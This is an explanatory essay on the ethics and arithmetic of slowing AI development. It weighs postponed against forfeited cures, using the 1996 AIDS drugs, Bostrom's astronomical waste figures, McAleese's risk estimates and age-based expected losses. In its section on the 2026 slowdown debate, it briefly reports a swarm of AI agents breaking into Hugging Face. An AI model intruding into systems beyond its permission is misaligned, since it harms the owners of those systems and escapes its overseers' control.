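# Why slowing AI postpones its benefits for humanity but forfeits them for people who die in the meantime

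## What is postponed and what is forfeited when AI is slowed

Many researchers, several heads of AI companies and some politicians want advanced AI to be developed more slowly, so that people have time to make it safe. The same technology may cure most diseases and greatly lengthen lives, and if it does, a slower pace would delay the cures. Humanity would still benefit from them, but some people now alive would die before they arrived. In the same way, the HIV drug combinations introduced in 1996 came too late for people who had already died of AIDS. How much this should weigh in deciding how fast to build AI depends partly on moral philosophy and partly on estimates of risk.

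### The year before the AIDS drugs

An estimated 50,140 people died of AIDS in the United States in 1995 and about 38,780 in 1996, a fall of 23%, according to Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figures reported by Cancer Network. The surveillance report *AIDS United States, 2000* dates the introduction of combination therapy in the country to 1996. Patients on this therapy take several antiretroviral drugs together to keep HIV infection from progressing to AIDS. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Incidence* attributes the first fall in deaths primarily to antiretroviral drugs. Deaths then fell faster. AP reported 21,460 in the first half of 1996 and 12,040 in the first half of 1997, and Relias Media's *CDC reports 10% increase in people living with AIDS* gives a little more than 17,000 for all of 1998.

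Suppose two people had advanced AIDS in the spring of 1995. One died that November. The other was still alive the next summer, started the new drug combination and recovered. Had the drugs come a year sooner, both might well have lived. For the survivor, the wait was a **postponement**, meaning that the same beneficiary receives the benefit later. For the patient who died, it was a **forfeiture**, meaning that a particular person never receives the benefit because they die before it arrives. (Advocates of brain preservation hope that some people who die could still benefit later.) A postponement can still do harm, since the survivor had a year of illness that earlier treatment would have prevented and may have suffered permanent losses, such as eyesight.

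Whether a delay postpones a benefit or forfeits it depends on who is being considered. For the United States as a whole, the delay postponed the drugs from 1995 to 1996, but the patient who died in November never got them.

Whether someone forfeits anything also depends on when they die. A person who died of AIDS in 1988 lost nothing through a delay from 1995 to 1996, because the drugs would have come too late on either date. Only people who die between the two dates can forfeit anything, and only if the drugs would have helped them. The drugs did not help everyone, since tens of thousands of people still died in 1996 even with them on the market, and Cancer Network noted that the fall in new AIDS cases came mostly among white Americans.

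The CDC figures give a rough estimate of how many deaths would have been avoided by the end of 1997 if the drugs had come a year sooner and the whole decline had moved with them. 1995 would have had the number of deaths recorded in 1996, 1996 the number recorded in 1997, and 1997 the number recorded in 1998. When the three yearly differences are added up, the middle years cancel, leaving the 1995 figure minus the 1998 figure, which is about 50,000 minus 17,000, or some 33,000 people. This estimate is crude, because prevention also contributed to the decline and some of the 33,000 would have died of AIDS a little later anyway. Still, it is well below 50,140, the number of deaths in the year of the delay, which might seem the obvious estimate.

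### The argument about AI

The case for counting deaths against an AI slowdown has the same shape, with one addition. It runs on four premises.

1. Advanced AI could greatly lengthen lives, by curing most diseases and perhaps by slowing or reversing ageing.
2. Slowing the development of AI delays those benefits.
3. Some people who would otherwise have received the benefits die during the delay.
4. Slowing the development of AI may lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

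This section assumes for the sake of argument that AI could greatly lengthen lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does the same in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he supposes that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would devise cures for all diseases and therapies that restore old people to youthful health. The evidence for this consists mainly of forecasts, many of them from people who run AI companies and have something to sell. A Townhall opinion column, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), recalls that one such executive promised radical benefits in 2024, and says that two years later Americans may fairly ask which diseases he can show them cured. If AI never cures any diseases, nobody forfeits anything in a slowdown, and the argument does not apply.

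The claim that slowing AI delays cures is also an assumption, and a questionable one. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that if a government stopped companies from building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could go on using the existing ones. She adds that those models alone could still transform medicine. If she is right, a good part of the medical benefit would come on time even if AI were slowed, and the assumption would hold only for cures that need systems nobody has built yet. Reversing ageing plausibly needs such systems, but a new antibiotic may not, since researchers already use current models to look for antibiotics.

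The premise about deaths is the least contentious. Bostrom estimates that about 170,000 people die each day from all causes. But the caution from the AIDS case applies more strongly here, because the cures are years away. Suppose they would arrive in 2034 at full speed, and that a year of slower work in 2027 moves them to 2035. The people who die in 2027 lose nothing by this, because they would have died before the cures at either speed. Those who forfeit the cures are among the people who die between 2034 and 2035. Nobody can say today who they are, though most of them are alive and many are already old. To estimate their number, one has to multiply the daily toll by the days between the two arrival dates, then reduce the result, since no medicine prevents every death or reaches everyone in its first year.

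The argument requires only that slowing AI may improve safety. How much it would help is disputed and depends on what people do with the extra time. Bostrom warns that a badly executed pause could do more harm than good.

The AIDS case lacks the safety premise. Nobody thought that releasing the new drugs early might kill every patient and all the healthy people too. The worry is that rushing AI could do this, and everyone alive would then forfeit its benefits. A person who wants to live to see the cures could therefore die waiting for them if AI is delayed, but could also die in a catastrophe if it is rushed. Bostrom compares this choice to that of a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

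Philosophers disagree about whose interests count, and the answer affects how to weigh deaths during a delay against the risk of extinction. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, delay harms someone who dies just before the cures arrive, but extinction does not harm the future generations who are never born because of it.

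On an impersonal view, value counts equally whoever enjoys it, including people whose existence depends on what we choose. A good life in the year 3000 then matters as much as a good life now, and extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths it causes because it would also prevent all those future lives.

Bostrom's paper takes up the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for later work, a choice that does much to shape his conclusions.

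### The slowdown debate of 2026

This question was long an academic one, but it became practical in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for a slower pace across the industry.

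In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and a swarm like July's could have done catastrophic damage if it had been more capable. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Now, he argues, researchers could learn a great deal. If slowing down bought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and companies spent it on making AI systems behave as intended, he expects the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. He does not want companies to stop training models.

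The same essay opens with medicine. Amodei had written on X in August that most human disease would become curable in about 5 to 10 years, and in the essay he repeats the forecast for most major diseases. His own father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. That is a forfeiture in the exact sense, yet Amodei asks for a slowdown. His position is consistent because he accepts all four premises and judges that the gain in safety is worth the time.

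The length of the delay varies widely between proposals. Some signatories of the July statement have a mild slowdown in mind. One of them, Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, expects a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". On that reading, cures might still come sooner than people expected a few years ago, and would be late only by comparison with an even faster course. But a person who died in the meantime would still miss a cure that the faster course would have brought in time.

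Amodei gave figures for his own proposed slowdown in November. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. The wait applies only to AI research, so it would not keep biologists from using a new model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's great benefits.

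Others want AI slowed far more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who doesn't know where the edge is. He likens the November offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop the car. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*. If a ban were never lifted, any cures that depend on superintelligence would never come, and both the patients and humanity as a whole would lose them.

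The politicians who refused a slowdown mostly talked about China. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax, and he and House Speaker Mike Johnson both cited the race with Beijing, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. By contrast, Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* (2026), published two weeks after Amodei's essay, asked at what point holding AI back would harm patients by delaying their diagnosis and treatment. Much of that column defends tools Amodei never proposed to slow, such as software that reads heart traces or spots nodules on a scan. Its argument is stronger when it cites general-purpose frontier models used to work on antibiotics, because he does want to slow those models.

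Townhall's November column cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their computing power to run their models for users. It proposes that each commit at least 75% to serving businesses, researchers and the public, with a national programme aimed at cancer. If that worked, AI's self-improvement would slow while medicine sped up, so slowing AI would not have to delay cures, at least for diseases within reach of present systems. The column also calls curing cancer before the end of Trump's term very doable, but offers little support for this beyond the computing power that companies have pledged.

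The bluntest reply is *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November. wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", reversing the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a global ban. (Bostrom had made the same reversal earlier in the year.) The argument is mainly about momentum. wolajacy holds that AI advances because computation steadily gets cheaper (Moore's law) and because of a surge of investment that depends on the mood of the markets. A pause would frighten investors away and leave only Moore's law driving progress, so a delay planned to last two years could last decades.

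This is a guess about markets, and wolajacy's own premises don't support the fear that the benefits would *never* arrive. In the long run, wolajacy concedes, Moore's law works, so a collapse of investment would by itself delay the benefits for humanity longer but not forfeit them. Someone who is seventy today, though, would almost certainly forfeit them if the delay lasted decades.

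## What a delay costs humanity as a whole

If cures that depend on advanced AI arrived decades late, humanity would still have them for the rest of its history. The loss from waiting depends on how long that history lasts and on what else changes in the meantime. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from delaying a much larger benefit, the settlement of other star systems. His main argument assumes the total view, an impersonal view on which the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being.

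### Lives lost per second

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10¹³ stars. He supposes that each star could power a planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating one human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Together, the computers could then run 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for each second.

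Some readers doubt that a computer could host a person, so he also gives a figure for biological humans. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. He assumes that these lives would be worth living, and says that the exact numbers matter less than how large they are. On the total view, it is a loss that these people never exist, even though no particular person forfeits anything.

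These figures seem to imply that speed is the most valuable thing anyone could work for. By that reasoning, Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research would be wrong if it delayed the settlement of space by even a second.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses a huge number of lives but only a tiny share of those that could be lived. At 10³⁸ lives a century, a one-year delay loses 10³⁶ lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and a single billion years at the same rate comes to 10⁴⁵ lives, so the delay loses a billionth of what extinction would. He concludes that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

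He doesn't set out the calculation, which is as follows. Let *T* be the number of years a settled civilisation would last, *v* the value it produces each year and *p* the chance of getting there without an existential catastrophe. With no delay, the expected value is *p* × *v* × *T*. If people wait *D* years, and this raises the chance of success by one percentage point without moving the end date, the expected value becomes (*p* + 0.01) × *v* × (*T* − *D*). The two are equal when *D* = 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01). Since *p* + 0.01 cannot be more than 1, this break-even delay is at least 1% of *T*, or 10 million years if *T* is a billion. If the chance of success is about even, it is nearly 20 million years, because the lost years might never have happened anyway.

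By the same calculation, Bostrom's figures imply, though he does not say so, that a one-year delay makes up for the benefits it postpones if it raises the chance of success by one part in a billion. For the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain, two parts in a billion would be enough.

An entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia, also called *Astronomical waste*, reaches a similar rate with a different argument, which it credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The cosmos is about 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if its usable resources were decaying by much more than one part in 10 billion a year. At that rate, a decade's delay loses about a billionth of what humanity could attain. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade is an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

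Bostrom sums up the advice for total utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!", though he adds that utilitarians who take a person-affecting view must also care about speed. His rule favours delay only if delay reduces that risk. By the same arithmetic, waiting a year would be a mistake if it raised the risk by even a few parts in a billion.

### When the end date is fixed

Humanity loses almost nothing from a one-year delay if four conditions hold. Everything that follows must happen a year later but otherwise unfold the same way. Human history must also end a year later, rather than on a fixed date. Nothing irreplaceable can be lost during the delay, and the delay must not make success less likely.

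The philosopher Toby Ord analyzes the condition about the end date in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws humanity's future as a curve whose height is the value produced at each moment, so the area under it is the value of the whole future. Advancing progress by a year shifts the curve left, and a delay shifts it right.

If humanity ends when the sun burns out or an asteroid strikes, delaying AI won't change the end date. A one-year delay therefore adds a year at today's level and removes a year at the end. The loss is the value of the final year minus the value of a year now. This is large in absolute terms if the final years are extremely good, with people on billions of worlds. But it doesn't grow with the length of the future, so the longer humanity lasts, the smaller the share of its total value it loses.

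Humanity might instead cause its own end, for example by inventing a technology that kills everyone soon after its discovery. A one-year delay would then push back the end by a year too, so humanity would gain an extra year at today's level and lose nothing later. That makes the delay slightly good, provided that life today is good on balance. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord likens advancing progress in this case to skipping a good early track on an album that gets better as it goes on. By the same comparison, a delay plays the early track twice. He does not try to settle which kind of ending is more likely.

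The settlement of space mostly fails this condition, since stars use up their fuel at the same rate whatever people do. But the resulting loss is small. If humanity lasts a million years, as a typical species does, Ord estimates that advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near term, and he thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. That comparison could change only if the last years, or a brief peak before them, were vastly better than the average. If they were a thousand times better, a year's delay would lose about one part in a thousand of the total value of humanity's future.

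### How much of the future to count

The break-even of one in a billion assumes a future of a billion years. Ord notes that the Earth will stay habitable for roughly that long, and that descendants who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times longer. But a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *the discount rate is not zero* points out that a constant yearly risk of extinction would reduce the value of this cosmic future by many orders of magnitude. At a risk of one in 10,000 a year, for example, humanity would last another 10,000 years on average, and the break-even for a year's delay would rise to about one in 10,000.

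Others would count distant well-being for less even if it were sure to arrive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes one approach, which gives the far future less weight because people today know so little about its future moral value. In the paper's figures, a discount rate of 1.4% a year values the future at 95 years of the present population's well-being, while a rate of 0.05% values it at 18,967 years. At the 1.4% rate, each year of delay takes about 1.4% off the value of the whole good future.

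Ord rejects discounting of this kind. He holds that people matter equally whenever they live, and he cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when benefits arrived if they went to others, such as future generations.

The break-even depends heavily on how we count the future. The figures below apply Bostrom's reasoning to different ways of counting it, assuming that success is otherwise nearly certain. If the chance of success is only 50%, each figure halves.

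| How much of the future counts | Gain in the chance of success that repays a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| All of it, discounted at 1.4% a year | about 1.4 percentage points |
| The next 500 years | 0.2 percentage points |
| All of it, discounted at 0.05% a year | about 0.05 percentage points |
| 1 million years, undiscounted | 0.0001 percentage points |
| 1 billion years, undiscounted | 0.0000001 percentage points |

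### When history does not simply move back

A delay may also change what happens afterwards. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, distinguishes speeding up development from changing its trajectory. Edison mostly made the light bulb arrive sooner, since someone else would have invented it later. The US Constitution, by contrast, came from a particular group of men, could easily have been different, and became hard to change once it existed.

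A pause in AI might only bring the same systems a year later, but it might also change which company or government builds the first superintelligence, and so whose values permanently shape the world. Such a change would easily outweigh the lost time. If the future lasts a billion years, a permanent change that made everything one millionth better or worse would matter as much as a thousand years of delay.

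Beckstead concludes that total utilitarians should care about good trajectories in general, not only about avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom replied by email that many bad trajectories already count as existential catastrophes, because they would leave humanity permanently far below what it could have reached. He added that civilisations that turn out good enough might all converge on something close to the best. Beckstead considers this a key question and leaves it open. He argues that Bostrom's argument alone cannot show that reducing existential risk matters more than other lasting improvements unless people can be highly confident in this convergence. If civilisations do not converge, the four conditions will rarely hold exactly, and a delay's side effects on power and values deserve more attention than its length.

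Unlike a one-off delay, a lasting slowdown creates a lag that keeps growing. Ord illustrates the reverse, a lasting speed-up, with a society that achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The cost of a lasting slowdown can therefore grow with the length of the future. It is much smaller if progress eventually levels off, because later generations reach the same plateau and spend nearly all their time there. The November proposals for AI companies to wait a fixed number of days after training each model could cause either a one-off delay or a lasting slowdown, depending on how long companies followed them.

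### What perishes during the wait

On the total view, deaths during a delay also count as a loss of the years those people would have lived. Bostrom's estimate of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. If each person who died during a year's delay would otherwise have lived another thousand years, and nobody was born to take their place, 62 billion years of life would be lost. If humanity stayed on Earth with a population of 10 billion for the next billion years, it would live 10 billion billion years in total, so the deaths would take away about six parts in a billion. That is several times the loss of the year itself, but still tiny compared with any real change in the risk of extinction.

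Permanent losses are harder to dismiss. Ord points out that saving a species, an ecosystem or a work of art can do good for as long as humanity lasts. If a delay meant losing a species that better technology would have saved, later generations would never make up the loss. But rushed technology might also destroy species that slower progress would have spared.

The largest possible loss from delaying AI is humanity itself, which something else could destroy in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares this danger with the safety gained by waiting. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that making it safe would take about 50 years of steady work. Each year of delay would then cut the risk by about one percentage point. He calls these estimates very uncertain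 and aims only to be within a factor of ten.

To estimate the risk of waiting, McAleese used Ord's estimates of the chance that various dangers cause an existential catastrophe within a century. The chance is about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all other natural disasters combined. McAleese calls these state risks, because they build up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable state, and a safe superintelligence could remove most of them. Together they add about 0.003 percentage points of risk for each year of delay, roughly 300 times less than the benefit he estimates from that year. He thinks humanity could wait a thousand years if these were the only dangers besides AI.

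New technologies are a more serious worry. McAleese treats each as a step risk, a one-time danger when it arrives. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made ones. Together they come to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. A safe superintelligence that came first could help people through these dangers, which is the strongest argument McAleese finds for haste. But 8% spread evenly over a century is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the reduction in risk McAleese expects from a year of safety work. Delay would add more risk than it removed if safety work ran into diminishing returns, or if one of these technologies were about to arrive.

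A pause could also make AI itself more dangerous. McAleese worries that computer hardware would keep getting cheaper until many small teams without safety staff could afford to build a superintelligence, and that a war between great powers during the wait could end cooperation and start a race. In his figure of one percentage point a year, he leaves out both risks and assumes that the extra time is spent on steady safety research. A pause that only let hardware accumulate could lower the chance of success, and then even the prospect of a future lasting billions of years would be a reason not to pause.

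### Whether anyone can predict so far ahead

All these sums depend on choices made now being able to change the distant future in a known direction. The essay *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* raises two relevant objections to this. The first is that nobody has any idea which present actions will have good or bad effects after a billion years. The second is that, even if people could make justified guesses, the expected effect of any action open to them now would be negligible.

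Ord answers that existential catastrophes are an exception. They could happen in our own time, they rule out any later recovery, and people can act to prevent them. It is easy to predict that humanity, once extinct, will still be extinct in a billion years. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) likewise look for effects that last because the world has entered a state it tends to stay in, and extinction is the clearest example.

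This reply is good on extinction but weaker on trajectories, since Beckstead himself says that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. The reply also doesn't show that a particular slowdown would reduce the risk of extinction. That depends on a forecast about engineering and politics over the next decade or two, which could be wrong. Nobody could measure a one-in-a-billion improvement or be sure that it was an improvement. Anyone arguing for delay needs evidence of a much larger effect, closer to the one McAleese guessed.

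The objection also weakens the case for haste, since someone who can't foresee the next billion years can't count the 10³⁶ lives supposedly lost in a year's delay either. That leaves the next few centuries, which are worth planning for according to the washout essay. Over 500 years, losing one year is at most as bad as a drop of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of success. The deaths during that year are a larger loss. If 62 million people each lost up to 500 years and nobody replaced them, the loss would be about 0.6% of all the years that 10 billion people would live in that time. Together, the two losses are equivalent to a drop of about 0.8 percentage points, or 0.4 if success is only as likely as McAleese supposed. His estimate that waiting adds one percentage point a year still favours waiting, but an error of the size he allows for could reverse that conclusion.

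## What a delay costs a person who dies before it ends

Suppose a woman called Ruth dies of a heart attack at 80, and two years later superintelligent AI produces a cure for ageing that gives old people the health of 20-year-olds. Humanity loses very little by waiting, but Ruth never gets the cure. How much she loses depends on whether dying is bad for the person who dies, and on which life we compare with the one she had.

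### Whether dying is bad for the person who dies

Philosophers who think death can harm the person who dies usually say it is bad because of what the person misses, a view called the deprivation account. Nagel (1970) argues in *Death* that being dead has no bad features of its own. If death is an evil, it is because life is good and the person who dies loses the rest of it.

Fred Feldman and other philosophers have made it more exact. In their version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), an event is bad for someone overall if it leaves them with less total well-being over their lifetime than they would otherwise have had. To judge a death, one compares the person's actual life with the life they would have had if they had not died then.

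The encyclopedia gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Her death was bad for her if she would otherwise have had 25 good years and then five bad ones, but it might have been good for her if those 25 years would have been wretched. A coming cure can also change whether a death is bad for the person who dies. Suppose Ruth was already ill when she died at 80 and faced two years of pain. Her death might have been good for her if no cure was coming, but if one would have arrived at the end of those two years, she lost centuries of good health.

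The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death harms anyone who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument roughly like this:

1. Only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad in themselves.
2. Anything else is good or bad for a person only if it causes such experiences.
3. Being dead is not an experience and causes none.
4. So being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who has died.

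If this is right, Ruth lost nothing by missing the cure, except that it might have spared her some pain while she was alive.

The second step is the weakest, because something can also be bad for a person by preventing good experiences. Someone who is unconscious during a joyful occasion misses it, and that is bad for her even if it never causes her pain.

A harder question for the deprivation account is when Ruth is worse off. She doesn't seem to be worse off before she dies, and afterwards she no longer exists. Feldman answers that there need not be a particular time, because her life as a whole contained less good than it would have if she had lived on. That seems enough, since we can compare two whole lives without picking a time at which one is worse.

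In *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, Voorhoeve (2018) defends Epicurus's view that death is not bad for the person who dies. He admits that this view appears to conflict with Epicurus's claim that pleasure is good, since it seems bad to lose enjoyable years. He argues that an Epicurean understanding of pleasure and of a complete life removes the conflict.

The Epicurean view doesn't help the case for slowing AI, though. If dying doesn't harm Ruth, then a sudden and painless extinction wouldn't harm the people it killed either. Anyone who cites Epicurus to argue that missing the cures is harmless must also give up the main self-interested reason that people alive today have to fear a catastrophe.

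### Nine years or twelve centuries

If the deprivation account is right, how much Ruth lost depends partly on how many more years she would have lived. The official *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera 2026) puts the average remaining life of an 80-year-old American at 9.4 years. About 90% of 80-year-olds live at least two more years.

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would let people keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life. That rate, roughly 0.07% a year, gives an average of about 1,400 more years of life. If Ruth had otherwise been as healthy as a typical 80-year-old, she would have had a 90% chance of reaching the cure, so she could have expected about 1,270 more years. This estimate is probably too high, because people who die at 80 are often sicker than average.

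Ruth lost about nine years compared with a normal life, but more than twelve centuries compared with the life she would have had if her heart had not failed. On the deprivation account, the second comparison is the right one, because the cure was two years away.

As with the AIDS drugs, a slowdown harmed her only if she died after the cure would otherwise have arrived but before it did. A one-year slowdown would have made no difference, because without it the cure would still have come a year after her death. A three-year slowdown would have deprived her of the full 1,400 years, because without it the cure would have come when she was 79. In that case, the slowdown and the heart attack would both have deprived her of largely the same years, so adding the two losses together would count most of those years twice.

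In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan instead measures how strong an interest a person has, when she dies, in the future she would lose. This "time-relative interest" depends on how good that future would be and on how closely her present mind is connected to the mind that would enjoy it, for example through memories, intentions and character. It helps explain why many people think death is worse for a 20-year-old than for a newborn, although the newborn would lose more years.

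Ruth at 80 would have a lot in common with Ruth at 90, but perhaps very little with Ruth at 900. McMahan's approach would therefore count the first decades after the cure almost in full and later centuries much less. Nobody knows how fast the connections would weaken. If they halved every 50 years, a life expectancy of 1,400 years would count as about 70, which is still several times what she would normally have had left.

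Bernard Williams had a related worry about living forever. He thought that someone who kept the same character would eventually become unbearably bored, while someone who changed enough to avoid boredom would hardly be recognisable as the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that gradual change is very different from ceasing to exist, and that many people would welcome it. Ordinary life supports this reply, since a ten-year-old's plans have little to do with what she will want at 80, but few people would say that she therefore has no stake in growing old.

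### Missing a cure that did not yet exist

Someone might accept all this and still say that Ruth only failed to gain those centuries, since she never had them to lose. Most people's lives would go better if they were geniuses, but it sounds odd to say that not being a genius harms them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a friend who decides to give you a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. You are much poorer than you would have been, yet it is not obvious that the stroke harmed you.

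The philosopher Kai Draper, cited in the encyclopedia, suggests that missing a good is harmless when the good was highly improbable, which may explain some of these cases. By that test, someone who died at 80 in 1900 was not harmed by missing a cure for ageing, because there was no realistic chance of one. Ruth's case is different because the cure was only two years away. The answer is less clear for an 80-year-old who dies in 2026, when nobody knows whether such a cure will ever exist.

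Nagel raises the same problem when he asks how possible something must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. Keats, who died at 24, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82, but Nagel says this doesn't show that Tolstoy lost little. He argues that death may be a misfortune even though everyone dies, because people already know the good things in life that it will end. A mole's blindness is different, since a mole cannot appreciate sight. If people normally lived for a thousand years, he writes, "death at 80 would be a tragedy", and he suspects that it already is one, though a very common one.

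This reply works better for Ruth than for the person who is not a genius, because the cure would have given her more of the healthy life she already had. Calling the missed cure a failure to gain doesn't make the difference between her life with it and her life without it any smaller.

The difference between taking something from a person and failing to provide it may still affect how strong Ruth's complaint is. Many people think taking is worse. A catastrophe would take about 50 years from a 30-year-old American, going by present death rates, while a slowdown would only keep Ruth from getting centuries of life that nobody has ever had. This favours waiting. The argument is weaker if a government forbids companies to build the system that would have produced the cure, since that is more like stopping a rescuer than declining to attempt a rescue.

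### What one year of delay costs at different ages

Nobody can know who will die just before a cure arrives, but one can estimate the expected years of life that a person of a given age loses from a one-year delay. The estimate is the person's chance of dying within the year (the mortality hazard) multiplied by the chance that AI succeeds and by the years of life that success would add.

Bostrom does not calculate this loss by age, so the figures here combine his assumptions about added years with American death rates and an illustrative 80% chance of success. Someone with a 0.1% chance of dying during the delay loses an expected 0.001 × 0.8 × 1,400 years, or about 1.1 years. For someone with a 5% chance, the expected loss is 56 years.

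The loss depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. Bostrom also considers a case in which it adds only 20, perhaps because ageing remains untreated. The person with a 5% hazard then loses 0.8 years.

The table uses the hazards given by Arias and colleagues.

| Age when the cure would have arrived | Chance of dying within a year | Expected loss if success adds 1,400 years | Expected loss if success adds 20 years |
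|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.10% | 1.1 years | 6 days |
| 40 | 0.22% | 2.5 years | 13 days |
| 60 | 0.88% | 10 years | 7 weeks |
| 70 | 1.8% | 20 years | 3.5 months |
| 80 | 4.6% | 52 years | 9 months |
| 90 | 13.8% | 155 years | 2.2 years |

In both cases, an 80-year-old loses over 40 times as much as a 27-year-old. These are averages, so someone with a serious illness may lose far more than others of the same age.

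The table uses people's ages when the cure would have arrived, not their ages today, which matters a lot if the cure is far off. If it is 20 years away, a person who is 70 today loses about 51 years on average from a one-year delay. A person who is 79 today loses only about 17, because just 5% of 79-year-olds live to 99 and most of the others would die before the cure even without the delay. The people with the most at stake are those who are likely to be old but still alive when the cure is due.

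A year's delay may also make AI safer. If it raised the chance of success from 80% to 81%, in line with McAleese's guess, people who survived the year would gain about 14 expected years of life. That gain exceeds the expected loss from waiting for anyone who would be younger than about 65 when the cure was due, but not for most older people. The best launch date for the population as a whole depends on how fast safety improves and how many people there are of each age.

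People may care about others as well as themselves. An old woman may prefer a delay for the sake of her grandchildren, while a young man may want a cure to come quickly because his parents are ill. Bostrom thinks these concerns might roughly cancel out.

### Whose loss should count most

If old people gain from speed and young people gain from waiting, one way to compare their gains is to add up the years of life, counting each year equally no matter who gets it. But some philosophers hold a view called prioritarianism, which says a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This goes further than the point that $100 is more useful to a poor person than to a rich one. Even if both would benefit equally, prioritarians would rather the poor person had the money.

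Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off generally favours launching superintelligence sooner. People who are sick or poor have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and many of them may not live through a delay. He finds that although poor countries have younger populations, people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because they die younger.

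It is less obvious whether old people are worse off than young people. Bostrom describes four ways to rank people by lifespan.

| Ranking | Who counts as worse off | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Years remaining | People who will die soon, most of them old | Speed |
| Years already had | The young | Waiting |
| Total years | People whose whole lives will be shortest | Speed in rich countries, according to Bostrom, but unclear in poor ones |
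| Full cup | People who may die before about 70 | Waiting |

Ranking people by years remaining would favour Ruth over almost any young person. But it has the awkward result that a five-year-old who will die at 14 counts as no worse off than an 80-year-old who will die at 89, since both have nine years left.

Ranking people by the years they have already lived avoids this, but Bostrom gives a good counterexample. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition and will both die at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years.

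Total years gives a sensible answer in both cases. The two patients with the genetic condition have equal claims, and the five-year-old is much worse off than the 80-year-old. Total years is the most plausible of the four, but its implications for AI are harder to work out. Bostrom expects medical progress to lengthen the lives of today's children even without superintelligence. He suggests that in rich countries, people aged about 80 may therefore have the shortest total lives on average, so giving them priority would favour developing AI faster.

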